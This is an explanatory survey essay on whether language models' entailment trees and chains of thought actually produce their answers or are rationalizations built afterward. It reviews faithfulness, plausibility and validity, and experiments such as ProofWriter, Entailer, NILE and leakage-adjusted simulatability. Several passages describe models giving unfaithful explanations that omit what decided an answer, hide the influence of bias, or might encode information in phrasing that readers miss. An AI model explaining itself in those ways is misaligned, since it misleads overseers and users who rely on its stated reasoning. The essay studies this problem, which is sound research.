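# Whether a Language Model's Entailment Tree Produced Its Answer or Was Built Afterward to Justify It

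## What an entailment tree is and how an answer can come before it

An entailment tree is an argument written in ordinary sentences and arranged as a tree. The leaves are the premises, which the argument takes as given. Two or three premises together support an intermediate conclusion, which combines with other premises or intermediate conclusions until the argument reaches the root, the statement to be proved. A reader with no training in logic can follow the tree and point to the exact step that looks wrong. This is most of its appeal to researchers who want language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to explain their answers.

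But a finished tree does not show whether the model reasoned from the premises to the answer or chose the answer first and then assembled premises that lead to it. Both processes can produce identical text.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, give an example from school science. The question is which of four measures would do most to relieve air traffic congestion at a busy airport: performance feedback for pilots, flight information for passengers, more aircraft at the airport, or more runways. The question comes with three facts, and the argument, lightly reworded, is as follows.

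- Premise 1: A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
- Premise 2: Airports have runways for airplanes.
- Premise 3: As the number of pathways in an area increases, traffic congestion there usually decreases.
- Intermediate conclusion, from premises 1 and 2: An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
- Root, from the intermediate conclusion and premise 3: As the number of runways at an airport increases, traffic congestion there usually decreases.

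The root matches the fourth option, more runways, but the reasoning is looser than it looks. Premise 2 is almost unnecessary, because if a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, then so is an airport runway, even without the premise that airports have runways. The tree also doesn't compare the four options. It supports the claim that runways relieve congestion, but the question asks what relieves it *most*, so whoever answers has to supply that comparison.

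Entailment in this literature is looser than deduction. The usual standard is that a conclusion must be what "a person would typically infer" from the sentences below it in the tree. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference* (2024) argues that researchers studying textual entailment never settled on one definition of validity, and instead collected human judgments on anything from strict deduction to fallible common sense. The word "usually" in premise 3 illustrates the problem. Some airports are congested because they lack gates or controllers, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the last step holds.

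### EntailmentBank and the answer in the hypothesis

Much of the work on these trees uses EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees that Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues built from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and described in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). Three graduate and undergraduate annotators wrote the trees. For each question, an on-screen tool showed them possibly relevant facts from an existing science corpus, and they could add their own when these weren't enough. They usually started with the lowest leaves, drew intermediate conclusions from them, and worked upward to a conclusion that answered the question. A different annotator then reviewed each step. The work took about 20 minutes per question and roughly 600 paid hours in total. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest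 have 17. In a sample of 100 steps, 42% substituted one thing for another, as when the upper step of the runway tree replaces pathways with runways, and 33% applied a general rule to a case.

The annotators of EntailmentBank wrote each tree from the leaves upward, but they already knew the answer when they began. They received each question with its correct option, and their guidelines required the tree's conclusion to combine the two in a declarative sentence. The order in which a tree was written therefore doesn't show whether the answer came first. A model that learns from these trees learns to build support for an answer that someone has already supplied.

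In all three tasks that Dalvi and colleagues set, the model receives a hypothesis, which is the question and its correct answer merged into one sentence. For the airport question, it might read "Adding runways would do most to relieve air traffic congestion at a busy airport." The model also receives sentences to build with and has to return a valid tree, in which the children of every node entail that node. Task 1 supplies exactly the leaves of the annotators' tree. Task 2 adds 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences to those leaves. Task 3 supplies the whole corpus, and the model has to find the relevant sentences.

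Their model for the job, EntailmentWriter, is an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model that they trained further on EntailmentBank. It writes a tree as a line of labels, leaves first. The runway tree would come out as "sent1 & sent2 -> int1: an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes; int1 & sent3 -> hypot". EntailmentWriter composes the intermediate conclusion itself, but the root appears only as the label "hypot", which refers to a sentence already in the input.

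On Task 1, 35.3% of EntailmentWriter's trees matched the annotators' tree in every respect. The figure fell to 25.6% on Task 2 and 2.9% on Task 3, where the search component found only about two thirds of the necessary sentences. This scoring counted valid trees as wrong if they were arranged differently. When the researchers rated 50 Task 1 trees by hand, they accepted 58%. Later systems scored higher. In *SEER*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller T5 with reinforcement learning, which rewards good steps, and reached 40.6%, 34.7% and 12.9% on the three tasks. GPT-4, prompted in three different ways, scored between 10.5% and 11.0% on Task 3. Shi et al. (2025) improved on earlier methods with rewards based on natural logic, a logic that operates directly on sentences. In *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, Gupta (2026) found that a specially trained model outperformed every prompting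 strategy in the comparison.

These numbers are mostly of historical interest here. They measure how closely a model's tree resembles a human one, and they can't show where an answer came from because the model is given the answer as part of its input.

A tree for a hypothesis therefore always comes after the answer. Creswell and Shanahan note this when they chart the dependencies in several systems. EntailmentWriter starts from the hypothesis, which depends on the question and the answer. If it is given a hypothesis that more *aircraft* relieve congestion, it still has to find sentences that lead to that hypothesis, and its output format doesn't allow it to give a different answer. Dalvi and colleagues hoped that trees would help people understand and debug a system's reasoning. A tree of this kind can partly do that by exposing a missing or false fact, but it doesn't record how a person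 or a machine chose the fourth option over the other three.

An entailment tree doesn't have to be built in this order. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) describes a system that starts with only the question at the root, predicts the tree's structure, and puts the placeholder word "answer" where the hypothesis would normally go. Creswell and Shanahan turn EntailmentBank into a question-answering test in which their model receives the question, the options and the facts, and has to produce both the proof and the answer. Other systems that answer questions by building trees also have to produce both.

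### RuleTaker and chain of thought

People can disagree about whether a reasoning step in school science holds. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) avoids this problem with RuleTaker, a set of small invented worlds. A program generates facts and rules in formal logic, derives everything that follows from them along with the proofs, and translates the facts and rules into simple English. Any statement without a proof counts as false. For example, if Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, then "Bob is green" is true, and a machine can check the proof line by line.

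Worlds of this kind make it easier to spot a tree whose conclusion does not follow from its premises. Creswell and Shanahan trained a version of EntailmentWriter to state an answer after its tree and tested it on ProofWriter, a later data set in the same style. They found that it often "cheats" by drawing a last conclusion that helps to answer the question but does not follow from the statements beneath it. The model presumably got such a conclusion from the question, or from some other source outside the step, even though the tree reads from the bottom up.

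Chain of thought resembles an entailment tree but is written as free-form text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solve arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems much better when a few worked examples in the prompt lead them to write intermediate reasoning steps before the answer. This text has no labels showing which sentences support which, so anyone who wants to test a single step must first decide what the steps are.

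### Three causal pictures

When a model writes a chain of thought, or a tree that ends in an answer, it generates the reasoning before the answer. That order does not make the reasoning a cause of the answer, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The reasoning and the answer can be causally related in three simple ways.

- Question → tree → answer. The tree produces the answer.
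- Question → answer → tree. The answer produces the tree.
- Tree ← question → answer. The question produces both separately.

If the tree produces the answer, the model needs the intermediate conclusions to reach "more runways", and the tree may be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what actually produced the answer. The tree is a post-hoc rationalization if the model builds it to fit an answer it already has. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines the equivalent for chains of thought as steps constructed after the fact to rationalize a predetermined answer. This can happen even when the model writes the tree before the answer, because it can have determined the answer internally before writing the first premise.

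The question can also produce the tree and the answer separately, a case that is easier to overlook. The airport question may trigger "more runways" by simple association, since only that option adds anything for airplanes to land on, and may separately trigger some familiar sentences about pathways and congestion. The tree and answer then agree because they have a common source. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, deliberately built something close to this. They trained one network both to answer questions and to explain the answers, and gave it only the question for each task. They called this a "reasoning" mode, in contrast to a "rationalizing" mode in which the explanation also depends on the answer. The term "reasoning" slightly overstates what the network does, because its answer does not depend on its explanation either.

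Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, draw similar diagrams for chains of thought. In their "causal chain", the reasoning produces the answer. In their "common cause", the instruction (the prompt with its question) produces the reasoning and the answer separately, but their text describes this case as a model explaining a "latent belief" of the answer. This combines two of the pictures above. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, apply the same interpretation to newer models that write out long reasoning before they respond. For many purposes combining the two pictures does no harm, since the answer doesn't depend on the explanation in either one. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the explanation depends on the answer.

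Bao and colleagues add two more arrangements. In "isolation", changing the instruction or the reasoning doesn't change the answer, as if the model had memorized it. In "full connection", both the instruction and the reasoning affect the answer. Full connection is natural for a language model, which can draw on every earlier word when it writes the next one. Fu and colleagues conclude that real behavior is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. The mixture also varies by task. In the tests by Bao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo fitted the common-cause diagram when it added long numbers and the causal chain when it solved school word problems. So a finding about a model on one kind of question may not hold for another kind.

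The original runway tree and its answer are consistent with all three explanations. An experimenter can test them by altering the tree. Suppose the root is changed to "as the number of aircraft at an airport increases, traffic congestion there usually decreases", and the model has to continue from there to an answer. If the tree produces the answer, the model should choose more aircraft, even though that answer is absurd. If the answer produces the tree, the model should still choose more runways, because it chose that answer before the tree existed. It should also choose more runways if the question produces both, since the question has not changed.

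Altering the tree therefore doesn't show whether it was built from the answer or merely shares a source with it. To find out, the experimenter has to change the answer and see whether the tree changes, for example by fixing the answer as more aircraft and asking the model for a supporting argument. The tree will then support more aircraft if it depends on the answer, but will still lead to runways if it depends only on the question.

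Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, make the first of these predictions precise, using structures such as grading rubrics and program traces instead of trees. Their diagram has an input, an intermediate structure and a decision, and a model may take a shortcut from the input straight to the decision. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from the structure, so every edit to the structure implies exactly one correct decision. If a chemistry rubric gives a student's answer two points for some step, and the experimenter flips that entry from true to false, the grade should drop by two points. A model that takes the shortcut will repeat the old grade, and one that mixes both routes will follow some edits and ignore others.

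The runway tree has no such rule, which limits which edits are informative. If we delete premise 2, the intermediate conclusion still follows from premise 1, so the answer should remain "more runways" under all three pictures. If we reverse premise 3, so that more pathways mean more congestion, a model that relies on the tree should stop answering "more runways", but the tree does not determine which of the other three options it should choose instead.

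## The difference between a faithful, a plausible and a valid tree

Someone who calls the runway tree a good explanation could mean that its steps are valid, that it is convincing, or that it shows how the model arrived at "more runways". A tree can have any one of these properties without the others, and evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

A tree is valid if every step follows from the statements below it. Creswell and Shanahan define this formally, much as logic textbooks do. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the inference from them. A sequence of steps is *connected* if every statement in every s either comes from the context (the facts supplied with the question) or is the i of an earlier step. The sequence is *valid* if it is connected and each i logically follows from its s. A reader can check validity without knowing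 anything about the model.

Validity doesn't require true premises. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes a question-answering system of the same name, which once concluded that desert plants grow closer together. Its premises were that deserts contain little water and that plants grow closer together as water decreases. The step is valid, but the second premise is false.

The other two definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

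### Trees that have one property and lack another

A valid tree can come after the answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model on invented worlds like those of RuleTaker. One version writes "True" or "False" before the proof, so the text of the proof can't have produced the answer. On questions that needed up to five steps, this version gave a correct proof, or correctly reported that none existed, 97% to 98% of the time. Trained on questions of at most three steps and tested on five-step questions, it got 93.7% of the answers right but only 35.1% of the proofs (in the setting where "Unknown" is also a possible answer). It evidently could reach answers without depending on the proofs it wrote.

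An invalid tree can produce the answer. Entailer builds trees for the competing answers to a question and picks the answer whose tree scores highest. In a test of 500 questions, it got 51 wrong that the same model answered correctly when asked directly, and its developers attributed 47% of these failures to bad reasoning. One tree's conclusion was that new leaves begin to grow in fall, and its premises were that old leaves begin to fall in fall and that new leaves begin to grow. The conclusion doesn't follow, but Entailer chose the answer because of this tree's high score, so the tree accurately shows how the system went wrong.

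In the airport example, a tree could be convincing but neither valid nor faithful. Suppose the user remarks in passing that passengers are probably the problem, and this leads the model to choose "flight information for passengers". The model then writes that informed passengers reach the gate on time, that late passengers delay departures, and that flight information would therefore do most to relieve congestion. A hurried reader might accept this. But the tree isn't valid, because the premises don't establish how much congestion late passengers cause or how the other three measures compare. It isn't faithful either, because it omits the remark that determined the model's answer.

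### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper because researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and who assumes the program's explanation describes how it reached its prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Some researchers still make this mistake. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation.

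Human raters can't tell by reading an explanation whether it matches the model's process, because if they already understood the process they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of explanations labeled "faithful" to grade new ones against. Explanations written by people can't be the standard either, because they show how the model should have reasoned, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show the wrong reasoning. This objection applies to EntailmentBank's scoring against human-written trees.

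Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to its decision, but instead highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighted text played no part in the decision.

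The claim that people cannot judge faithfulness is a little too strong. An experimenter can know what decided one answer without understanding the model in general, for example by planting a decisive hint in the question. A person can then check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Nobody can observe true faithfulness directly, but *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful chains of thought, names two ways to approximate it, which are constructing such cases and having human experts do an audit. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection would apply to an audit in which the experts only read the explanations, but not to one in which they also saw how the answer responds to experiments.

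Entailer's user study shows what ratings can establish. Six people from the developers' institute compared Entailer's explanations with those of Macaw, another question-answering system, for 100 science questions. They didn't know that the explanations came from different systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in more than 70% of cases for Entailer and 34% for Macaw. They also judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct, and preferred Entailer's explanation 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%.

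These ratings measure validity and plausibility. Asking people about validity is reasonable, since entailment here rests on human judgment. But if Entailer had picked its answers at random and written the same trees afterward, the raters would have seen the same text and had no reason to score it differently. Tafjord and colleagues describe the trees as showing how an answer was derived, and only the way Entailer selects its answers can support that claim. If it did select these answers by their trees, the remaining judgments (just under 30%) concern trees that were selected without clearly supporting their conclusions.

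The study also covered only single-step trees for correct answers, so its ratings provide little evidence about long trees or wrong answers, where an overseer most needs an explanation.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg's second claim is that nobody should expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation only approximates the model's process, so for some inputs it will diverge from what the model did. Researchers could therefore always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful, and doing so had become a habit. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted measures that could show when a method is faithful enough to use, either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, but they left the design of those measures to others.

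Trees need this too, because in a fifth of the Entailer failures above, one premise nearly repeated the conclusion. Entailer computes a tree's score from the model's confidence in each premise and in the step from premises to conclusion, so the score of such a tree depends heavily on the model's unexplained confidence in a near copy of the conclusion. The tree did select the answer, but it reveals very little about why.

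*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures the degree to which an explanation is faithful. It compares the concepts in the question that the explanation implies influenced the answer with those that actually did, as estimated by changing the concepts and observing how the answers change. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of social bias. Such measures are still proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

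### Whether training for plausibility costs faithfulness

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that the usual way of training language models favors plausible explanations. Models first learn from human writing, which teaches them to sound like people explaining themselves. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that raters like. Raters can see whether an explanation is coherent but not whether it is faithful, so they reward coherence. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this reduces faithfulness, but they did not test it.

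They worry most about high-stakes uses such as medicine. In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and attributes the prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin levels. This reassures the physician, but the prediction actually depends on the day of the week of the appointment. By contrast, when a student asks for the value of 5!, the model may have memorized 120. Reporting that faithfully would teach the student nothing, whereas 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 would show how to calculate the answer.

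Two later studies found plausibility and faithfulness rising together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate plausibility and reports a positive correlation on two data sets, but cautions that the sample was small. In *LExT* (2025), which tested models on medical questions, Llama and Gemma did well on both measures, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron did badly on both.

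I don't think this refutes Agarwal and colleagues.

Both studies compare different models, and a more capable model may well write explanations that are both more convincing and more accurate. The conjecture is about how a single model changes with more training to please its raters, so testing it would mean comparing that model before and after the training. Readers also can't infer from a correlation across models whether a particular convincing tree is faithful.

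### What papers on proofs mean by "faithful"

Papers on proofs use the word "faithful" in at least three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

The Entailer paper calls a chain of reasoning faithful if the answer follows from it, and truthful if the model itself confirms the chain's statements when asked. Faithfulness in this sense is close to what validity means here, and human ratings or a step-by-step check can support it. But the paper later uses "faithful" in a different sense. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a combined mode, in which Entailer can choose the model's direct answer over the one with the best tree. They warn that this mode loses the guarantee of faithfulness because the chosen answer may not be the one with the highest-scoring proof, as happened on 16.8% of questions in one data set and 14.2% in the other. An answer can follow from its tree just as well in this mode,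 so the lost guarantee is that the tree selected the answer. That is a causal claim, and only the design of the system or an experiment can support it.

Creswell and Shanahan call a system's reasoning faithful if its computations mirror the definition of logical validity. This combines a causal requirement with a logical one. A system can be designed to meet the causal requirement by controlling which statements each component receives. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that this doesn't ensure every inference is correct, so someone still has to check the steps. If a step fails the check, the tree is invalid, but it may still be an accurate record of how the system reached its answer.

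The ProofWriter paper calls a proof faithful if its steps are ones the model actually took. A second version of ProofWriter derives one conclusion at a time, adds it to the known facts and repeats until nothing new follows. It then looks for the statement being tested among its conclusions and assembles the proof from the steps that led to it. A log of the run is good evidence of this kind of faithfulness, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at each step.

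The version that writes its answer first has no such log. Tafjord and colleagues checked its proofs by asking the model about each step separately, and the model confirmed nearly all the correct proofs of the lengths it had trained on. This shows that the model accepts the steps when asked, but not that it used them to reach its answer. Agreement between a proof and its answer doesn't show this either. Somov and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same answer by a shortcut.

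Newer papers still don't agree on what "faithful" means. *FACT-E* (2026) defines "intra-chain faithfulness" by the logical dependence between steps and the correctness of their content, which is again closer to validity. Barez and colleagues list soundness, meaning correct reasoning, among four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. They say soundness isn't strictly required, because the model itself can reason incorrectly, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. Their first position is better, because replacing the unsound tree about fall leaves with a sound one would have hidden the mistake that led Entailer to its answer.

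### Why a tree that comes after the answer can still be faithful

Lanham and colleagues write that post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after reaching its conclusion, can be faithful, and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

Suppose the model works out internally that runways are pathways and that more pathways relieve congestion, chooses "more runways", and then writes the runway tree. The tree is post-hoc because it played no part in producing the answer, but it is still faithful because it describes the steps the model used. People do something similar when they solve a problem in their heads and write out the solution afterward.

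Conversely, a model may need to write its reasoning to reach the answer and still not reveal how it got there. Lanham and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. The extra text might give the model room for further computation that the words don't describe, or the model might encode information in its phrasing or punctuation that a human reader would miss. They found little sign of either in the model they tested. They also note that reasoning that isn't post-hoc has fewer ways of being unfaithful, so evidence that a tree came before the decision still supports its faithfulness.

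*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness can occur separately. Researchers often treat an answer that stays the same with and without a chain of thought as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. In this study, such answers were mostly to questions where the model already had strong beliefs, while unfaithfulness by itself was more likely where its beliefs were weak.

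Not everyone accepts that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for a faithful chain of thought, where P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer.

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the chain is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer.
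- Necessity: A depends causally on C. Changing the chain changes the answer.

The conditions are logically independent. For example, the tree about late passengers is sufficient because its root names an option, but incomplete because it omits the user's remark. Jia and colleagues use necessity to distinguish reasoning from post-hoc rationalization, and no one can establish necessity from a transcript alone. By their definition, the runway tree that the model writes after working everything out internally is unfaithful, however accurate it is.

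Necessity is also hard to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains and the second in 54.3%, so the researchers expected the first to score higher on necessity. But the second scored higher on one of their measures, which compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the chain, and they concluded that this measure is biased. Admitting to a hint is closer to completeness than to necessity, though, so the two rankings could differ even if the measure were perfect.

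The definition of "faithful" affects how to interpret an experiment that alters a tree. If someone reverses premise 3 and the model still answers "more runways", that is evidence that the model did not need the written tree, and Jia and colleagues would count the tree as unfaithful. On the definition used here, the tree could still accurately record reasoning the model had already done. Ruling that out requires evidence that something missing from the tree, such as a planted hint, decided the answer.

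## Whether the answer or the explanation is written first

Before altering a tree, an overseer can check whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

A language model writes from left to right. It takes the question and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one and repeats. If the output begins "More runways, because a runway is a kind of pathway", the model had already written the answer when it began the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. The same is true of ProofWriter's answer-first proofs. If an entailment tree comes before the answer, it may have influenced the answer, but the order alone can't confirm that it did.

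Researchers call the two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists a third group, models that predict and explain jointly. A joint model that writes a single text still has to write either the answer or the explanation first.

The order in which the system generated the text matters, and it may differ from the order on the screen. The rule also holds only if the system keeps the answer it wrote. Entailer, for example, generates each tree after the candidate answer that tree supports but before the final choice, which depends on the trees' scores.

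### Early systems in both orders

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to label each pair by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed, because someone holding a stick is not empty-handed. The people who wrote the explanations saw the correct label first, as EntailmentBank's annotators did.

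Camburu and colleagues trained some networks to write the explanation first and others to choose the answer first. The predict-then-explain network chose a label and then wrote an explanation with that label as its first word. It got 83.96% of the labels right, about the same as a network that gave no explanations (84.01%). But the researchers judged only 34.68% of its explanations correct for 80 sentence pairs it had labeled correctly.

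For explain-then-predict, Camburu and colleagues used two networks. One wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and the other chose a label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell slightly, to 81.59%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. A version with attention, which lets a network look back at individual words, reached 81.71% label accuracy and 64.27% correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues concluded that explain-then-predict can be trusted more to reach correct labels for the right reasons. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because they selected the predict-first system for its label accuracy and the other two for how well they predicted the text of human explanations, and only one of the three had attention.

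Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to read a question and its options and write an explanation following the words "commonsense says". A second model, BERT, then read the question and GPT's explanation and chose an answer. BERT got 63.8% of the development questions right without explanations and 72.6% with them. On the test questions, this system beat the best earlier result by about 10 percentage points. When the order was reversed, so that GPT saw the answer followed by "because", the margin over that earlier result was about 6 points.

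The gain suggests that GPT's text influenced BERT's choices, but it doesn't show that BERT followed an argument. GPT could have settled on an answer and then revealed it in the explanation. This is a serious possibility because BERT chose the right answer 84.5% of the time when it received the human explanations and the options but not the question, far more often than when it had the question and no explanation.

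### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation leaks the label if a reader can tell the answer from the explanation alone. "More runways is the only option that makes sense" leaks the answer to the airport question without giving a reason. The runway tree also leaks the answer, since its root is about runways, but it supports the answer too. An entailment tree leaks the label by design if its root combines the question with the answer.

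Some good explanations don't reveal the answer. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Such explanations are rare in their data, where a network that saw only the human explanation predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. In CommonsenseQA, 58% of the human explanations contain the correct answer.

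Hase and colleagues wanted to measure how much an explanation tells an observer about a model's answer beyond giving it away. Their observer, which they call a simulator, is another language model that tries to guess the first model's answer ŷ. It guesses three times, from the question x, from the explanation e, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator guesses correctly from e alone. Its gain is

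1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x],

where each term is 1 if the simulator guesses correctly from the items after the bar and 0 if it doesn't. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) averages the gain separately over leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then takes the midpoint:

LAS = ½ (LAS for non-leaking explanations + LAS for leaking explanations).

Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, with these invented results.

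| Explanations | Number | Correct guesses from the question | Correct guesses from both | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | +0.40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 90 | +0.30 |

By the plain average, the explanations appear to help considerably. The LAS is only ½ (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15, or 15 points on Hase and colleagues' scale, because the non-leaking explanations slightly lowered the simulator's accuracy. The adjustment reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of giving away the answer. An explanation that only names the answer still counts as a gain in the leaking group whenever the simulator would have predicted wrongly from the question alone.

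Hase and colleagues compared explanations that models wrote with and without access to the answer. They tested two designs on two data sets, and the explanations written with the answer scored higher in all four comparisons. In the better design, explanations written with the answer scored 6.74 on the sentence pairs and 10.32 on CommonsenseQA, while those written without it scored 0.55 and 3.76. Human explanations scored 4.31 and 14.73, respectively.

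This result is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but it provides little evidence about whether they caused the answers. A writer who knows the answer can produce text that points to it, so rationalizations have an advantage on any test of this kind. Human ratings have a related weakness. When Hase and colleagues asked people to rate the explanations, the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

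*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that avoids much of the problem. An observer predicts how the model will answer a related question, with or without seeing the explanation. The observer sees the model's original answer in both cases, so repeating that answer in the explanation adds no information. An explanation that passes could still be an accurate description written after the answer.

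### Writing an explanation for every answer

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that the explain-then-predict system for e-SNLI resembles post-hoc rationalization, because a network that has learned to explain the correct label must first infer that label. People also tend to explain each label in a characteristic form. For example, "Just because there are people doesn't mean they are on the tarmac" has the typical form of an explanation for "neutral". The second network, which predicts the label from the explanation, could therefore rely on the sentence's form and ignore its content.

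Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, writes an explanation for each of the three labels. A scoring network then reads the sentence pair with these explanations and picks a label. For the airport question, this would mean writing an argument for each of the four measures and then choosing a measure based on those arguments. Kumar and Talukdar preferred this design because they could swap the explanations and see whether the label changed.

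One version of NILE was trained without the step that taught the scoring network to prefer the right explanation to one taken from a different sentence pair. In the first test, the sentence pair was removed and only the explanations were left. This version still chose the right label 69.4% of the time, against 46.1% for the full NILE. It therefore looked more faithful by a common standard, that the explanation should be sufficient for the prediction.

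The second test supported the opposite conclusion. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label, written about other people and objects. The simpler version's accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so it had hardly used the explanations' content. It had presumably used their form to identify the label under consideration and then based its prediction on the pair itself. NILE's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance for three labels.

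NILE's choice clearly depends on having explanations that match the sentence pair, but it may not depend on the arguments in them. The scoring network might check only that an explanation mentions the right people and objects before scoring the pair from the sentences alone. Kumar and Talukdar had trained NILE to resist this swap, and they acknowledge that it could have learned other biases.

### How closely labels and explanations are tied

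A system could prevent this by hiding the question from the component that chooses the answer, as the two-network system of Camburu and colleagues did. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) examined the drawbacks of this approach in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They trained versions of T5 on e-SNLI and on two editions of the CommonsenseQA explanations, one with three options per question and the other with five.

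Human explanations often depend on the question. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense as a reason to choose "have fun", but a reader needs the question to know what the choice is about. Given the human explanation and the options, T5 got 84.84% of the three-option questions right, and 90.42% when it also had the question. On the five-option questions, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%. The difference was only about one point on e-SNLI, whose annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations.

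Explaining before choosing also produced worse explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave model-written explanations to a network trained to infer answers from human-written ones. On the three-option questions, the network got 62.00% right with explanations from a joint model, which writes the answer and then the explanation, and 53.47% with explanations from a model that had never trained on the answers. An overseer may have to choose between a design whose answer must come from its explanation and one that explains better.

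Since the joint model writes its answer first, its explanation can't have caused that answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran two tests to see whether the answer and explanation at least depend on the same things inside the model.

- **Robustness equivalence.** They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the question. In the three-option test, answers and explanations both stayed stable at low noise and both broke down at about the same higher level.
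- **Feature importance agreement.** They estimated which words in the question mattered most to the answer, masked those words, and retrained the model. Its explanations got worse than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation likewise reduced the accuracy of the answers.

A model that failed these tests would be suspect, because its explanation would depend on different information from its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the properties they test necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could pass even if it produced its answer and explanation independently of each other, as long as both depended on the same words in the question.

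### The two orders in prompted models

With larger language models, researchers could switch the order of answer and explanation without retraining, by switching it in a few worked examples in the prompt. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tried both orders with four models on e-SNLI, on a difficult version of the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, and on a synthetic test. In the synthetic test, the model has to work out who hangs out with a student from facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", mixed with distractors.

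Which order worked better depended on the model and the task. The strongest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did better on all three tasks when it explained first. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, improved from 53.2% to 58.2% on HotpotQA when it explained first, but fell from 56.8% to 41.8% on e-SNLI.

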